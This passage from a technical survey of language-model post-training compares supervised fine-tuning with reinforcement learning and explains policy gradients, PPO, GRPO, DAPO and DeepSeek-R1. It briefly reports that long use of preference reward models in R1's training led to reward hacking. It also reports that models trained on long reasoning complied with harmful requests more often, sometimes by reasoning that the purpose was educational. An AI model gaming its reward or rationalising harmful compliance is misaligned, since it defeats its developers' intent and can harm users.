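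This can happen because forward KL heavily penalises a model for giving reference text a low probability, so a model that avoids these penalties can beat one whose complete responses are closer to the source. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up a separate loss for each token can have an error that grows at least in proportion to response length. This includes methods that query an expert during training, so the result does not favour on-policy imitation. A method that avoids this growth exists in theory, but it requires an impractical search.

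A small student paired with a large teacher is an obvious case of mismatch. The compressed Qwen3 models described earlier, whose performance dropped most on long answers, are another.

The second assumption can fail too. Foster and colleagues lengthened two tasks, a simulated walking robot and the Atari game Beamrider, from 50 to 500 steps, and the gap between learner and expert did not grow. In the task closest to language, a small transformer learned to close sequences of brackets in the right order by imitating another transformer. There, with the number of examples fixed, the gap widened as the sequences became longer. Foster and colleagues explain that longer sequences need a more complex expert, and as indirect evidence they show that the experts' weights grew with length. Long mathematical solutions may be harder to imitate for the same reason.

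On-policy training can also have an advantage unrelated to length. In a two-step task, for example, the expert's first step might follow a complicated pattern, while an easy second step can correct any first step. A learner trained only on demonstrations has to learn the complicated pattern, but one that can get the expert's advice after its own first step needs to learn only the correction. Foster and colleagues call their example of this "somewhat contrived", but a similar situation may arise when a small model is trained to copy a large one's style.

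### The claim that supervised training memorises

Chu and colleagues (2025) argue the opposing case in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained models on tasks with text and images, then tested them with changes to the instructions or the appearance of the tasks. In one task, the card game General Points, the player combines four cards into an expression that equals 24. The jack, queen and king each count as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The supervised models did well under the training rules but often failed under new ones. Models given reinforcement learning after supervised training did better under the new rules.

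Lin and colleagues reproduced the failure and extended it to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Training prompts used the commands up, down, left and right. Test prompts replaced these with numbers, letters or symbols and explained the new code. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to answer without reasoning. The model solved 98 per cent of Sokoban puzzles with the original commands and none with the new ones. In General Points, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time under the training rules and 6 per cent when the face cards counted as 11, 12 and 13.

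To find out why, they gave the model a prompt that asked for numbers but counted only the original words as correct. The model succeeded 93 per cent of the time. It had learned to play Sokoban but to ignore the list of commands, which carried no information because it was the same in every training example. Llama 3.1 8B behaved this way in both games. Qwen2.5 did not in General Points, where it scored 1 per cent on the equivalent test, so fixed instructions do not explain every failure.

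### Varied prompts and worked reasoning

Lin and colleagues tried two changes to the data. They varied the prompts by giving the Sokoban moves random names in each example and changing the values of the face cards. They also replaced bare answers with worked reasoning from Qwen3 8B, which they had first trained on each game with reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5 7B in per cent.

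| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, moves renamed as symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, as trained | Cards, face cards 11–13 | Cards, five instead of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 84 | 9 | 78 | 7 | 1 |
| Worked reasoning | 100 | 22 | 28 | 95 | 86 | 26 |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100 | 100 | 40 | 96 | 89 | 29 |
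| Reinforcement learning after a short supervised stage | 90 | 55 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 22 |

Varied prompts made the model follow its instructions but did little for harder puzzles. Worked reasoning helped with those, but the model still often failed when the moves had new names. With both changes, supervised training beat reinforcement learning in every column except one for Llama, the game with five cards, where reinforcement learning scored 37 per cent and supervised training 23 per cent.

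This refutes the claim that supervised training can only memorise. It is weaker evidence that supervised training is the better method, because the comparison has no reinforcement learning run with varied prompts. Without varied prompts, supervised training on worked reasoning did better on the card game, but reinforcement learning did better when symbols replaced the Sokoban moves. Lin and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which inflates every method's scores. The worked reasoning came from a model trained with reinforcement learning on the same games.

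### Longer training, better solutions and stronger models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that earlier studies had stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 correct mathematics solutions with long reasoning, written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass over the data, they saw the familiar pattern of large gains in mathematics and small gains or losses elsewhere. They continued for eight passes, and several of the scores that had dipped rose above the original model's. Responses became very long during the dip and shortened again as performance recovered.

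The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. These are the scores of Qwen3-14B, in per cent, after the full training schedule on different data:

| Training data | AIME24 (competition mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | IFEval (following instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
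| Correct solutions with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions, reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| NuminaMath, a collection with lower-quality solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| Long reasoning about Countdown | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

The Countdown result is hard to explain as memorisation. The model was fine-tuned only on a simple arithmetic game, yet its score in competition mathematics nearly tripled. Ren and colleagues suggest that it learned general habits, such as checking its work and abandoning a failed approach. Weaker models trained on the same data gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and tended to produce longer responses without better reasoning.

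After training on long reasoning, models also complied with harmful requests more often, sometimes after concluding in their reasoning that the purpose was educational. The increase was much smaller when the training solutions contained no reasoning.

These gains are measured against the original model, so they show that the benefits of supervised training can carry over to new subjects, but not how it compares with reinforcement learning. The teacher, Qwen3-32B, had also been trained with reinforcement learning.

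### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Both groups obtained their worked solutions by rejection sampling. A model writes several responses to each prompt, a verifier discards the wrong ones, and the student trains on the rest with the ordinary supervised loss. When the responses come from another model, this is off-policy distillation with the wrong answers removed. A model can also train on its own correct responses, as STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) did with written explanations.

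Training on one's own correct responses is close to reinforcement learning. Take a single prompt, a reward $r$ of 1 or 0, and let $p$ be the model's chance of a correct response. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = p\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi(y)\mid y \text{ is correct}\right]$$

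The average on the right is the direction in which supervised training on the model's own correct responses moves the weights. On a single prompt, the first update therefore has the same average direction under both methods. Over a whole dataset, the updates differ because the factor $p$ gives easy prompts more weight in reinforcement learning, while a dataset with one correct response per prompt weights all solved prompts equally. The methods also diverge as training continues unless the developer keeps sampling new responses, because stored ones become off-policy after the first update.

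### Matching the number of rollouts

Training on one correct response per prompt uses much less text than reinforcement learning does. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, asked whether this difference explained the weaker results of supervised training. They first trained Qwen2.5 7B with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against others for the same prompt. The training used about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight sampled responses for each. The model's average score on 12 tests of reasoning outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8.

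The supervised runs started again from the original Qwen2.5 7B and used rollouts from two sources, the model already trained with GRPO and Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. With one correct rollout per problem, both versions did about as well as reinforcement learning in mathematics but fell behind on general reasoning. They scored 38.7 with data from the GRPO-trained model and 34.9 with data from Qwen3-14B. A mixture of 70 per cent from the GRPO-trained model and 30 per cent from Qwen3-14B scored higher, at 40.1.

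They then matched the supervised data to the reinforcement learning run in three ways:

- One correct rollout for each problem that the run had solved at least once gave about 10,000 examples. General reasoning was better than with a correct rollout for nearly every problem, perhaps because problems beyond the model's reach do harm.
- The same number of correct rollouts per problem as in the run gave 39,623 examples. This brought general reasoning close to the level of reinforcement learning.
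- The same total number of rollouts gave 138,264 examples, of which 98,641 had wrong final answers. This closed the remaining gap.

| Training | General reasoning, one correct rollout per problem | General reasoning, 138,264 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, GRPO-trained model's data | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Supervised, 90% GRPO-trained model and 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |
| Supervised, Qwen3-14B's data | 34.9 | 36.7 |
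| Reinforcement learning | – | 43.8 |

The benefit of training on wrong rollouts is surprising, since the supervised loss treats them like correct ones. Hou and colleagues argue that most of the reasoning in them is sound. Two language models judged samples of the wrong rollouts and rated the intermediate steps correct or mostly correct in 91 and 82 per cent of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong rollouts with new correct ones also made little difference, giving a score of 43.4 instead of 43.7.

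Several passes over fewer rollouts, with about the same total compute, gave lower scores on general reasoning, so extra compute was not the reason for the improvement. Ren and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. With the same number of training steps, eight passes over 2,500 examples scored 59.9 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 46.8 per cent for one pass over 20,000. But a single pass over Hou and colleagues' full dataset already includes each problem eight times with different solutions. Both results are consistent with the idea that training on the same problem repeatedly helps a model, and helps more if the solution is new each time.

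Hou and colleagues believe that the additional rollouts help because they contain rare solution methods. They used Qwen3-32B to label the methods in the data, which gave 138 methods. One rollout per problem from the GRPO-trained model covered 101 of them, and eight covered 132. They also tested removing the rollouts that used rare methods. The student then used those methods less on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and reached a correct answer with them 40 times instead of 108. This is good evidence that rare methods carry over to new subjects, but the counts do not measure how much these methods add to the overall score.

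Hou and colleagues also prove, for a simplified one-layer transformer, that supervised training follows the frequencies in its data and can fail on rare methods, while reinforcement learning gives every correct answer about the same probability. But the proof assumes that reinforcement learning uses the exact expected reward, which lets it learn from correct answers that a real model would almost never sample.

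### How far the matched comparison supports supervised training

The best mixture beat reinforcement learning by 0.6 points, but each score has a standard error of about 0.4. This difference could easily be due to chance, especially as the mixture was the best of three and Hou and colleagues did not repeat training with different random seeds. With Qwen3-8B-Base as the student, the best mixture was 50/50, which scored 42.6 against 42.5 for reinforcement learning, while the 90/10 mixture scored 41.3. It is safer to conclude that supervised training matched reinforcement learning than that it did better.

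The size of the original gap is also hard to interpret. On MMLU-Pro, the model trained on one Qwen3-14B rollout per problem scored 1.1 per cent, though random guessing among ten options would give about 10. Many of its responses probably lacked an answer in a form the scoring program could read. MMLU-Pro and its variant MMLU-Pro+ account for about 70 per cent of this model's gap to reinforcement learning. On the other ten tests, the 70/30 mixture with one rollout per problem averaged 44.5, and reinforcement learning averaged 44.7. The extra rollouts may have helped partly by training the model to finish its answers properly.

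More importantly, at least 90 per cent of the rollouts in the best result for Qwen2.5 came from a model that had already completed the reinforcement learning run. The supervised recipe therefore needed that run, about as many new rollouts as the run had used, and then its own training. It is a good way to copy a skill into another model, but it does not replace the on-policy training that produced the skill.

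This pattern fits Foster and colleagues' theory. The GRPO-trained model and its student have the same architecture, so the student can in principle match its teacher exactly, and with enough samples it performed equally well. The student is smaller than Qwen3-14B and may be unable to match it. When trained on the same number of rollouts from Qwen3-14B, the student scored 7.1 points below reinforcement learning. The corresponding gap for Qwen3-8B-Base was 2.8 points.

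Those gaps may overstate the weakness of data from a stronger model. Hou and colleagues trained for one pass over their data at a low learning rate, and Ren and colleagues found that short training and low learning rates both weaken transfer to new subjects. A better test of supervised training on its own would use the same quantity of solutions produced without reinforcement learning, such as human solutions or correct rollouts from the original Qwen2.5. Hou and colleagues have shown that the supervised loss does not prevent good generalisation, but not that developers can obtain the necessary data without on-policy training.

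### Reweighted and blended losses

Some researchers change the supervised loss instead of the data. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, start from the fact that its gradient can be written as an average over the model's own samples. For a reference response $y^*$,

$$-\nabla \log\pi(y^*) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi(y)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

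where $\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]$ is 1 if the sample is the reference and 0 otherwise. In this form, supervised training resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of $1/\pi(y)$ for reproducing the reference, so the least likely references earn enormous rewards. Wu, Zhou and colleagues cancel this by multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability, and they report better generalisation.

The correction also weakens learning from tokens the model finds unlikely. For a reference token with probability $p$, the gradient on the token's logit has magnitude $1-p$ under the ordinary loss and $p(1-p)$ under the reweighted loss. At $p = 0.5$ the magnitude drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but at $p = 0.01$ it drops from 0.99 to about 0.01. This protects the model from odd or faulty references, but makes supervised training much less able to teach it something new. Ren and colleagues note that these experiments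 used solutions of uneven quality, where such protection is most useful.

Other methods limit how far the model moves. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu et al., 2025) clips the loss so that no update raises a token's probability too sharply. According to Lin and colleagues, this preserves varied output and improves generalisation. Lin and colleagues themselves added penalties for moving away from the original model. These improved on plain answer-only training but helped less with new instructions than varied prompts did, and sometimes reduced performance on the training task.

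Qin and Springenberg (2025) show that supervised training on selected good responses maximises a lower bound on expected reward, and that the bound becomes looser as the model moves away from a reference model. To tighten the bound, their method gives selected responses more weight.

The simplest way to combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning is to do one after the other, as Lin and colleagues did. Ten supervised steps first made it possible for the model to earn rewards, and reinforcement learning then raised Qwen2.5 7B to 93 per cent on General Points. Fu and colleagues (2025) combine both kinds of training in a single stage, in a method called SRFT. Hou and colleagues cite SRFT among the evidence that models trained with verifiable rewards can apply what they learn to new subjects.

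## Reinforcement learning from the model's own samples

The best data for supervised fine-tuning often comes from models already trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning needs only prompts and a way to score responses. The model generates the responses, a reward model or verifier scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

### The policy gradient

For a single prompt, the expected reward is a sum over every possible response, $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Changing the weights changes the probabilities but not the rewards, so the gradient is

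$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla\pi(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right]$$

The first sum is impossible to compute in practice because there are too many possible responses to list, even short ones. The second step uses the identity $\nabla\pi = \pi\nabla\log\pi$ to weight each term by its response's probability again. This makes the sum an average over the model's own samples, which a program can estimate from a few responses.

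The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is a sum with one term per token. Each term is the direction in which supervised training would move the weights to make that token more likely. A policy-gradient update therefore resembles rejection-sampling fine-tuning, except that each response is weighted by its reward. The update uses the reward's value but not its derivative, so a program can compute the reward by running code against tests or comparing a final answer with the right one.

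### Baselines and noise

Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from every reward leaves the average update unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[b\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\right] = b\sum_y\nabla\pi(y) = b\,\nabla\sum_y\pi(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

Subtracting the same baseline from every response's reward does not change the average gradient, because the responses' probabilities add up to 1. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the same proof in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* for a baseline that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far, but not on the next token. Researchers call the reward minus the baseline the advantage.

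A good baseline reduces noise in the updates. Suppose a one-token answer is right half the time, and the derivative of its log-probability with respect to some weight is +0.5 for the right answer and −0.5 for the wrong one. With rewards of 1 and 0, the update is 0.5 after a right answer and 0 after a wrong one, an average of 0.25. Subtracting a baseline of 0.5 from each reward makes the update 0.25 in both cases. If the scoring program added 100 to every reward and there were no baseline, the updates would be 50.5 and −50. The average would still be 0.25, but estimating it accurately would take a great many samples.

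When a long response gets a single final reward, the gradient estimate is noisy even with a baseline. Suppose one token decides whether the answer is right, and 1,000 other tokens are coin tosses with no effect on it. The deciding token still contributes 0.25 every time, while each of the others contributes +0.25 or −0.25 at random. If all of them act on the same weight, the random part is typically about $0.25 \times \sqrt{1{,}000} = 7.9$, some 32 times the useful part. It would take an average over about 1,000 responses to bring the noise down to the size of the signal. Real responses are less noisy than this because the model gives many of its tokens a probability close to 1, and those tokens contribute almost nothing.

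### Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the policy gradient to tasks with no checkable answer, such as writing a helpful reply. It became widely known through ChatGPT. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on example responses and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model.
2. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt.
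3. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score. The usual loss treats the difference in scores as the log-odds of a preference, so a lead of one point means a 73 per cent chance that people prefer that response.
4. The current model responds to new prompts, and the reward model scores the responses.
5. An algorithm called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) updates the weights, and steps 4 and 5 repeat.

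PPO adds a fourth model, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. It predicts the final reward from the text so far and serves as a baseline for each token. If the prediction is 0.6 before a token and 0.2 after it, that token's estimated advantage is −0.4. In practice, PPO combines such differences over several tokens.

PPO also limits how far each batch of responses can move the model. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the model wrote the response, and maximises

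$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right), \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and $\epsilon$ is often 0.2. A token with a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage gets no further push once it reaches 0.60. With a negative advantage, the push stops at 0.40. According to Lambert, developers commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch. At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping matters only for the later ones, when the responses have become slightly stale.

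The last component is a KL penalty. At each token, the program subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the reward falls by about 0.07 for a token whose probability has doubled since the start of training. The penalty discourages text that differs too much from the reference model's responses, because the reward model was trained on responses like those and its scores become unreliable on very different text.

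### GRPO: comparing responses to the same prompt

The value model takes up a lot of memory and is hard to train, since only the last token of a response normally receives a score. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, replaced it with a comparison between responses. Their method, GRPO, samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

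If the model writes eight responses and two are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = +1.73$, and each wrong one has $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. These figures use the population standard deviation, as *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) does. Software that divides by $G-1$ in the variance gives +1.62 and −0.54. Every token in a response receives the same advantage, which GRPO uses in PPO's clipped objective. GRPO puts the KL penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

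The group mean is not quite a valid baseline because it includes the response's own reward. Before the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the average update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$, or 7/8 here. A related method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), avoids this shrinkage by comparing each response's reward with the average reward of the others.

If all eight responses are correct, the mean is 1 and every advantage is 0. If all eight are wrong, the mean is 0 and so is every advantage. Either way the reward gives the model nothing to learn from, though the computer has done the work of generating eight responses. For a prompt that the model solves with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$:

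| Chance of a correct response | No signal, 8 responses | No signal, 16 responses | No signal, 64 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 25% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

The figures for 75, 90 and 99 per cent are the same as those for 25, 10 and 1 per cent, so a model also learns little from prompts it almost always answers correctly.

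### Practice on the prefixes the model reaches

Reinforcement learning addresses exposure bias by scoring the model on its own text. Suppose the model writes 7 × 8 = 54 halfway through a solution. In some rollouts it carries the mistake through to a wrong answer, while in others it checks the line, corrects it to 56 and gets the answer right. Training then makes the model more likely to check its work after this kind of mistake, which a clean reference solution would never contain. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the chance of reaching a useful prefix from the chance of choosing a good token after it. Reinforcement learning can improve both, since it also makes the original mistake less likely.

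Unlike DAgger, however, it has no expert to supply the correction, so the model has to find one by sampling.

Shao and colleagues trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on its own correct responses, sampled either from the original supervised model or from the current model as it trained. The two methods did about equally well at first, but sampling from the current model did clearly better later, when that model had moved away from the original. This is consistent with exposure bias, but fresh samples also improve as the model does, so they may have been better training data. The gains of full reinforcement learning over supervised training can't all be attributed to reducing exposure bias either, because it also rewards correct text over merely likely text.

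### One reward for many tokens

A single reward does not show which token was wrong. If a response's reasoning is correct for 400 tokens and then contains an error, GRPO gives every token the same advantage of −0.58. In a correct response, unnecessary steps get the same +1.73 as the key step. Credit assignment is the task of working out which actions led to the reward.

Comparing responses solves part of the problem. In the group with two correct answers, suppose one opening step appears in both correct responses and in three of the wrong ones. Its total advantage is $2 \times 1.73 - 3 \times 0.58 = +1.73$, so it becomes more likely. A step that appears only in wrong responses becomes less likely, and one that appears in all eight has a total advantage of 0. Over many prompts, good steps become more likely and bad steps less likely, but this happens slowly because long responses soon diverge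 and seldom contain the same step after the same text.

Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, in which a reward model scores each step of the reasoning. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If three steps score +0.5, −1.5 and −0.5, their tokens receive −1.5, −2.0 and −0.5. The faulty second step gets the largest penalty, but the sound first step is also penalised because later steps scored badly. PPO's value model can in principle avoid penalising the sound step, if its predictions are accurate enough to fall at the faulty token and not before.

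### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), which described a model called R1-Zero, trained with GRPO directly from DeepSeek-V3-Base with no supervised stage. The reward depended on the correctness of the final answer and the format of the response. Each step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million responses. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent (the first version of the paper gave 71.0). Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7 per cent. Responses grew from hundreds to thousands of tokens, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches.

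R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek alternated the two kinds of training:

1. Supervised training on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning.
2. Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with an added reward for keeping to one language. This made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.
3. Rejection sampling and more supervised training, on about 800,000 examples according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated).
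4. Reinforcement learning on a wider range of prompts for 1,700 steps. Reward models trained on preferences took part only in the last 400, because longer use led to reward hacking.

The researcher Huan Sun called R1 "quite influential" in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* and linked it to almost all work on reinforcement learning for language models up to that point in 2025.

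Some of that work overstated what the training had added. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote phrases such as "Aha" and "wait" and corrected itself before any reinforcement learning. They also found that a model's score before training depended heavily on the prompt format. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a popular base model for such experiments, averaged 33.1 per cent on five mathematics tests when it received the bare question and 7.9 per cent in R1's format. After reinforcement learning on suitable questions, it reached about 40 per cent with either format, so the same training could appear to add 32 points or 7. This criticism applies more to the smaller replications than to R1-Zero, whose base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, rarely answers a bare question at all.

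### Length bias, difficulty bias and Dr. GRPO

GRPO's loss averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. In the example above, each token gets a push of −0.0058 in a wrong answer of 100 tokens and −0.00058 in one of 1,000. Liu and colleagues argue that this trains the model to write longer answers when it is wrong and shorter ones when it is right. They found the same averaging in five open-source implementations of PPO, although PPO's formula does not include it.

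Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of the response's length and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. In training runs on Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO's responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while the length of Dr. GRPO's levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers on the tests were also much shorter than GRPO's. Longer responses during training therefore don't necessarily indicate better reasoning. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that models produced longer text when they trained on wrong responses as well as correct ones, as expected from the argument.

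However, the correction did little for accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that Dr. GRPO maintained performance while using fewer tokens. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared the effects of training on correct and on wrong responses, and the pattern of results was the same with and without the length bias.

Whether the division by the standard deviation is a fault is less clear. These are the advantages in a group of eight:

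| Correct responses | GRPO: correct, wrong | Dr. GRPO: correct, wrong | GRPO: sum of sizes | Dr. GRPO: sum of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.88, −0.13 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 2 | +1.73, −0.58 | +0.75, −0.25 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 4 | +1.00, −1.00 | +0.50, −0.50 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO, groups split evenly between correct and incorrect responses have the most influence. A group with one correct response has 66 per cent as much influence under GRPO and 44 per cent as much under Dr. GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the bias as larger advantages for very easy and very hard prompts, which is true of the rare response in such a group, such as the single correct one at +2.65, but not of the group as a whole.

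The practical difference between GRPO and Dr. GRPO may be small. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 prompts with groups of eight. Prompts with success rates below 10 or above 90 per cent received 17.0 per cent of the total gradient under GRPO and 14.3 per cent under Dr. GRPO. Each prompt had its own single parameter, so the simulation did not model how learning on one prompt affects another. Lambert points out that GRPO's extra weight on prompts near the extremes may be useful, because a hard problem with one correct response is valuable to learn from. Dr. GRPO is the right choice for maximising the average success rate.

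### DAPO

Yu and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, started from a disappointing attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. Plain GRPO brought Qwen2.5-32B to 30 per cent on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek had reported 47 for the same base model. Their method, DAPO, makes four changes:

- **Dynamic sampling** discards prompts whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of prompts with mixed results.
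- **A token-level loss** averages over all the tokens in a group at once, so a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response.
- **Overlong reward shaping** changes how training treats responses that hit the length limit. A sound solution that runs out of space would otherwise count as wrong. DAPO instead applies a penalty that grows gradually from 0 at 16,384 tokens to −1 at 20,480.
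- **Clip-Higher** raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, to slow entropy collapse, the loss of variety in the model's responses. With the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 faced no effective limit.

Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time, introducing the treatment of overlong responses in two parts:

| Training | AIME 2024 (%) |
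|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring responses that hit the length limit | 36 |
| + Clip-Higher | 38 |
| + gradual length penalty | 41 |
| + token-level loss | 42 |
| + dynamic sampling | 50 |

The final model beat DeepSeek's 47 per cent with half as many training steps. The size of each gain depends on the order in which the changes were added, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence, but the larger ones are more convincing. Changing the treatment of overlong responses added nine of the 20 points and dynamic sampling added eight, so much of GRPO's shortfall came from mislabelled or uninformative groups rather than from the policy gradient itself.

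*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that dynamic sampling wastes computation on responses that training never uses. Yu and colleagues argue that a few very long responses usually determine the generation time anyway, and they report that their run reached the same accuracy sooner with dynamic sampling. The method keeps problems that the model never solves from filling the batch, but it can't extract a training signal from them.

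### KL coefficient, learning rate and clipping

GRPO also requires choices that do not carry over easily from one project to another:

| Setting | DeepSeekMath | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000003 | 0.000001 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.04 | 0.001 | No KL term |
| Responses per prompt | 64 | 16 | 16 |
| Longest response (tokens) | 1,024 | 32,768, later 65,536 | 20,480 |

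If the learning rate is too high, a few noisy groups can push the model in the wrong direction. If it is too low, the model learns little from rollouts that take a lot of compute to generate. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. In GRPO, the balance between the reward and the KL term also varies across prompts, because the standard deviation rescales the reward but not the KL term. Successful settings vary widely in the table, but the models and tasks differ too, so the table doesn't show how sensitive any one run was to its settings.

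In R1's first reinforcement learning stage, DeepSeek set the clipping parameter $\epsilon$ to 10, so a token's probability could grow elevenfold before clipping took effect. They warn that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and that a high one can make training unstable.

Many developers now leave out the KL term when a verifier supplies the reward. Liu and colleagues argue that a rule for checking answers stays accurate however far the model moves from the reference model, which removes the original reason for the KL term. Dropping the term also saves the memory that the reference model would occupy. The argument covers only the accuracy of the reward, and a KL term may still help protect abilities that the reward does not measure.

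### Reinforcement learning in 2026

Developers now use reinforcement learning as one of several training stages. Lambert's account from November 2026 describes supervised training for format and instruction following, preference training for style, and reinforcement learning with verifiers for tasks such as mathematics and code. The basic policy gradient is the same as in R1, and much of the recent work is about running it at scale.

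Reasoning models may write 10,000 to more than 100,000 tokens per answer, so generating rollouts takes most of the training time. If every processor waited for the slowest response, many would sit idle. Developers therefore run generation and training on separate groups of processors, which exchange responses and updated weights. The responses then come from slightly older weights than the ones being trained, so training in large systems is only approximately on-policy.

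Even with identical weights, the two groups can compute different probabilities for the same token because they run different software with different numerical precision. A token may have a probability of 0.10 in generation and 0.12 in training, for example. A common remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the training probability to the generation probability, here 1.2, and caps the ratio at a value such as 2. The cap prevents a few extreme ratios from dominating an update but introduces a small bias. Lambert lists six major open-source training frameworks that have adopted truncated importance sampling.

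Two newer algorithms address a weakness in PPO's clipping, which can remove the gradient from rare tokens that matter to the reasoning. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) computes one ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its token ratios. If one token in a 100-token response has a ratio of 3 and the rest have 1, the mean is 1.01, so a single erratic token has little effect. Clipping then keeps or drops the gradient for the whole response, with limits much closer to 1 than PPO's. Clipped Importance Sampling Policy Optimization (CISPO) limits the weight on each token but never sets its gradient to zero. Both algorithms are meant for very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token and tend to produce unstable ratios. Lambert notes that there is less evidence that they help smaller models.

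Reinforcement learning is also increasingly used to train agents, which are models that call tools, run code and browse the web over many steps. An agent's early choices can affect its reward much later, which makes credit assignment even harder. Lambert suggests that discounting, which gives less weight to later rewards, may become useful again for such tasks, although nearly all RLHF systems leave it out.

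## Learning from stored samples and preferences

Reinforcement learning discards each response after a few updates, despite the compute needed to generate it. Off-policy training avoids much of this compute by reusing stored responses. A developer can generate responses once, have people compare them once, and train many models on the resulting data. Developers who use public collections of human preferences can skip both the generation and the comparison.

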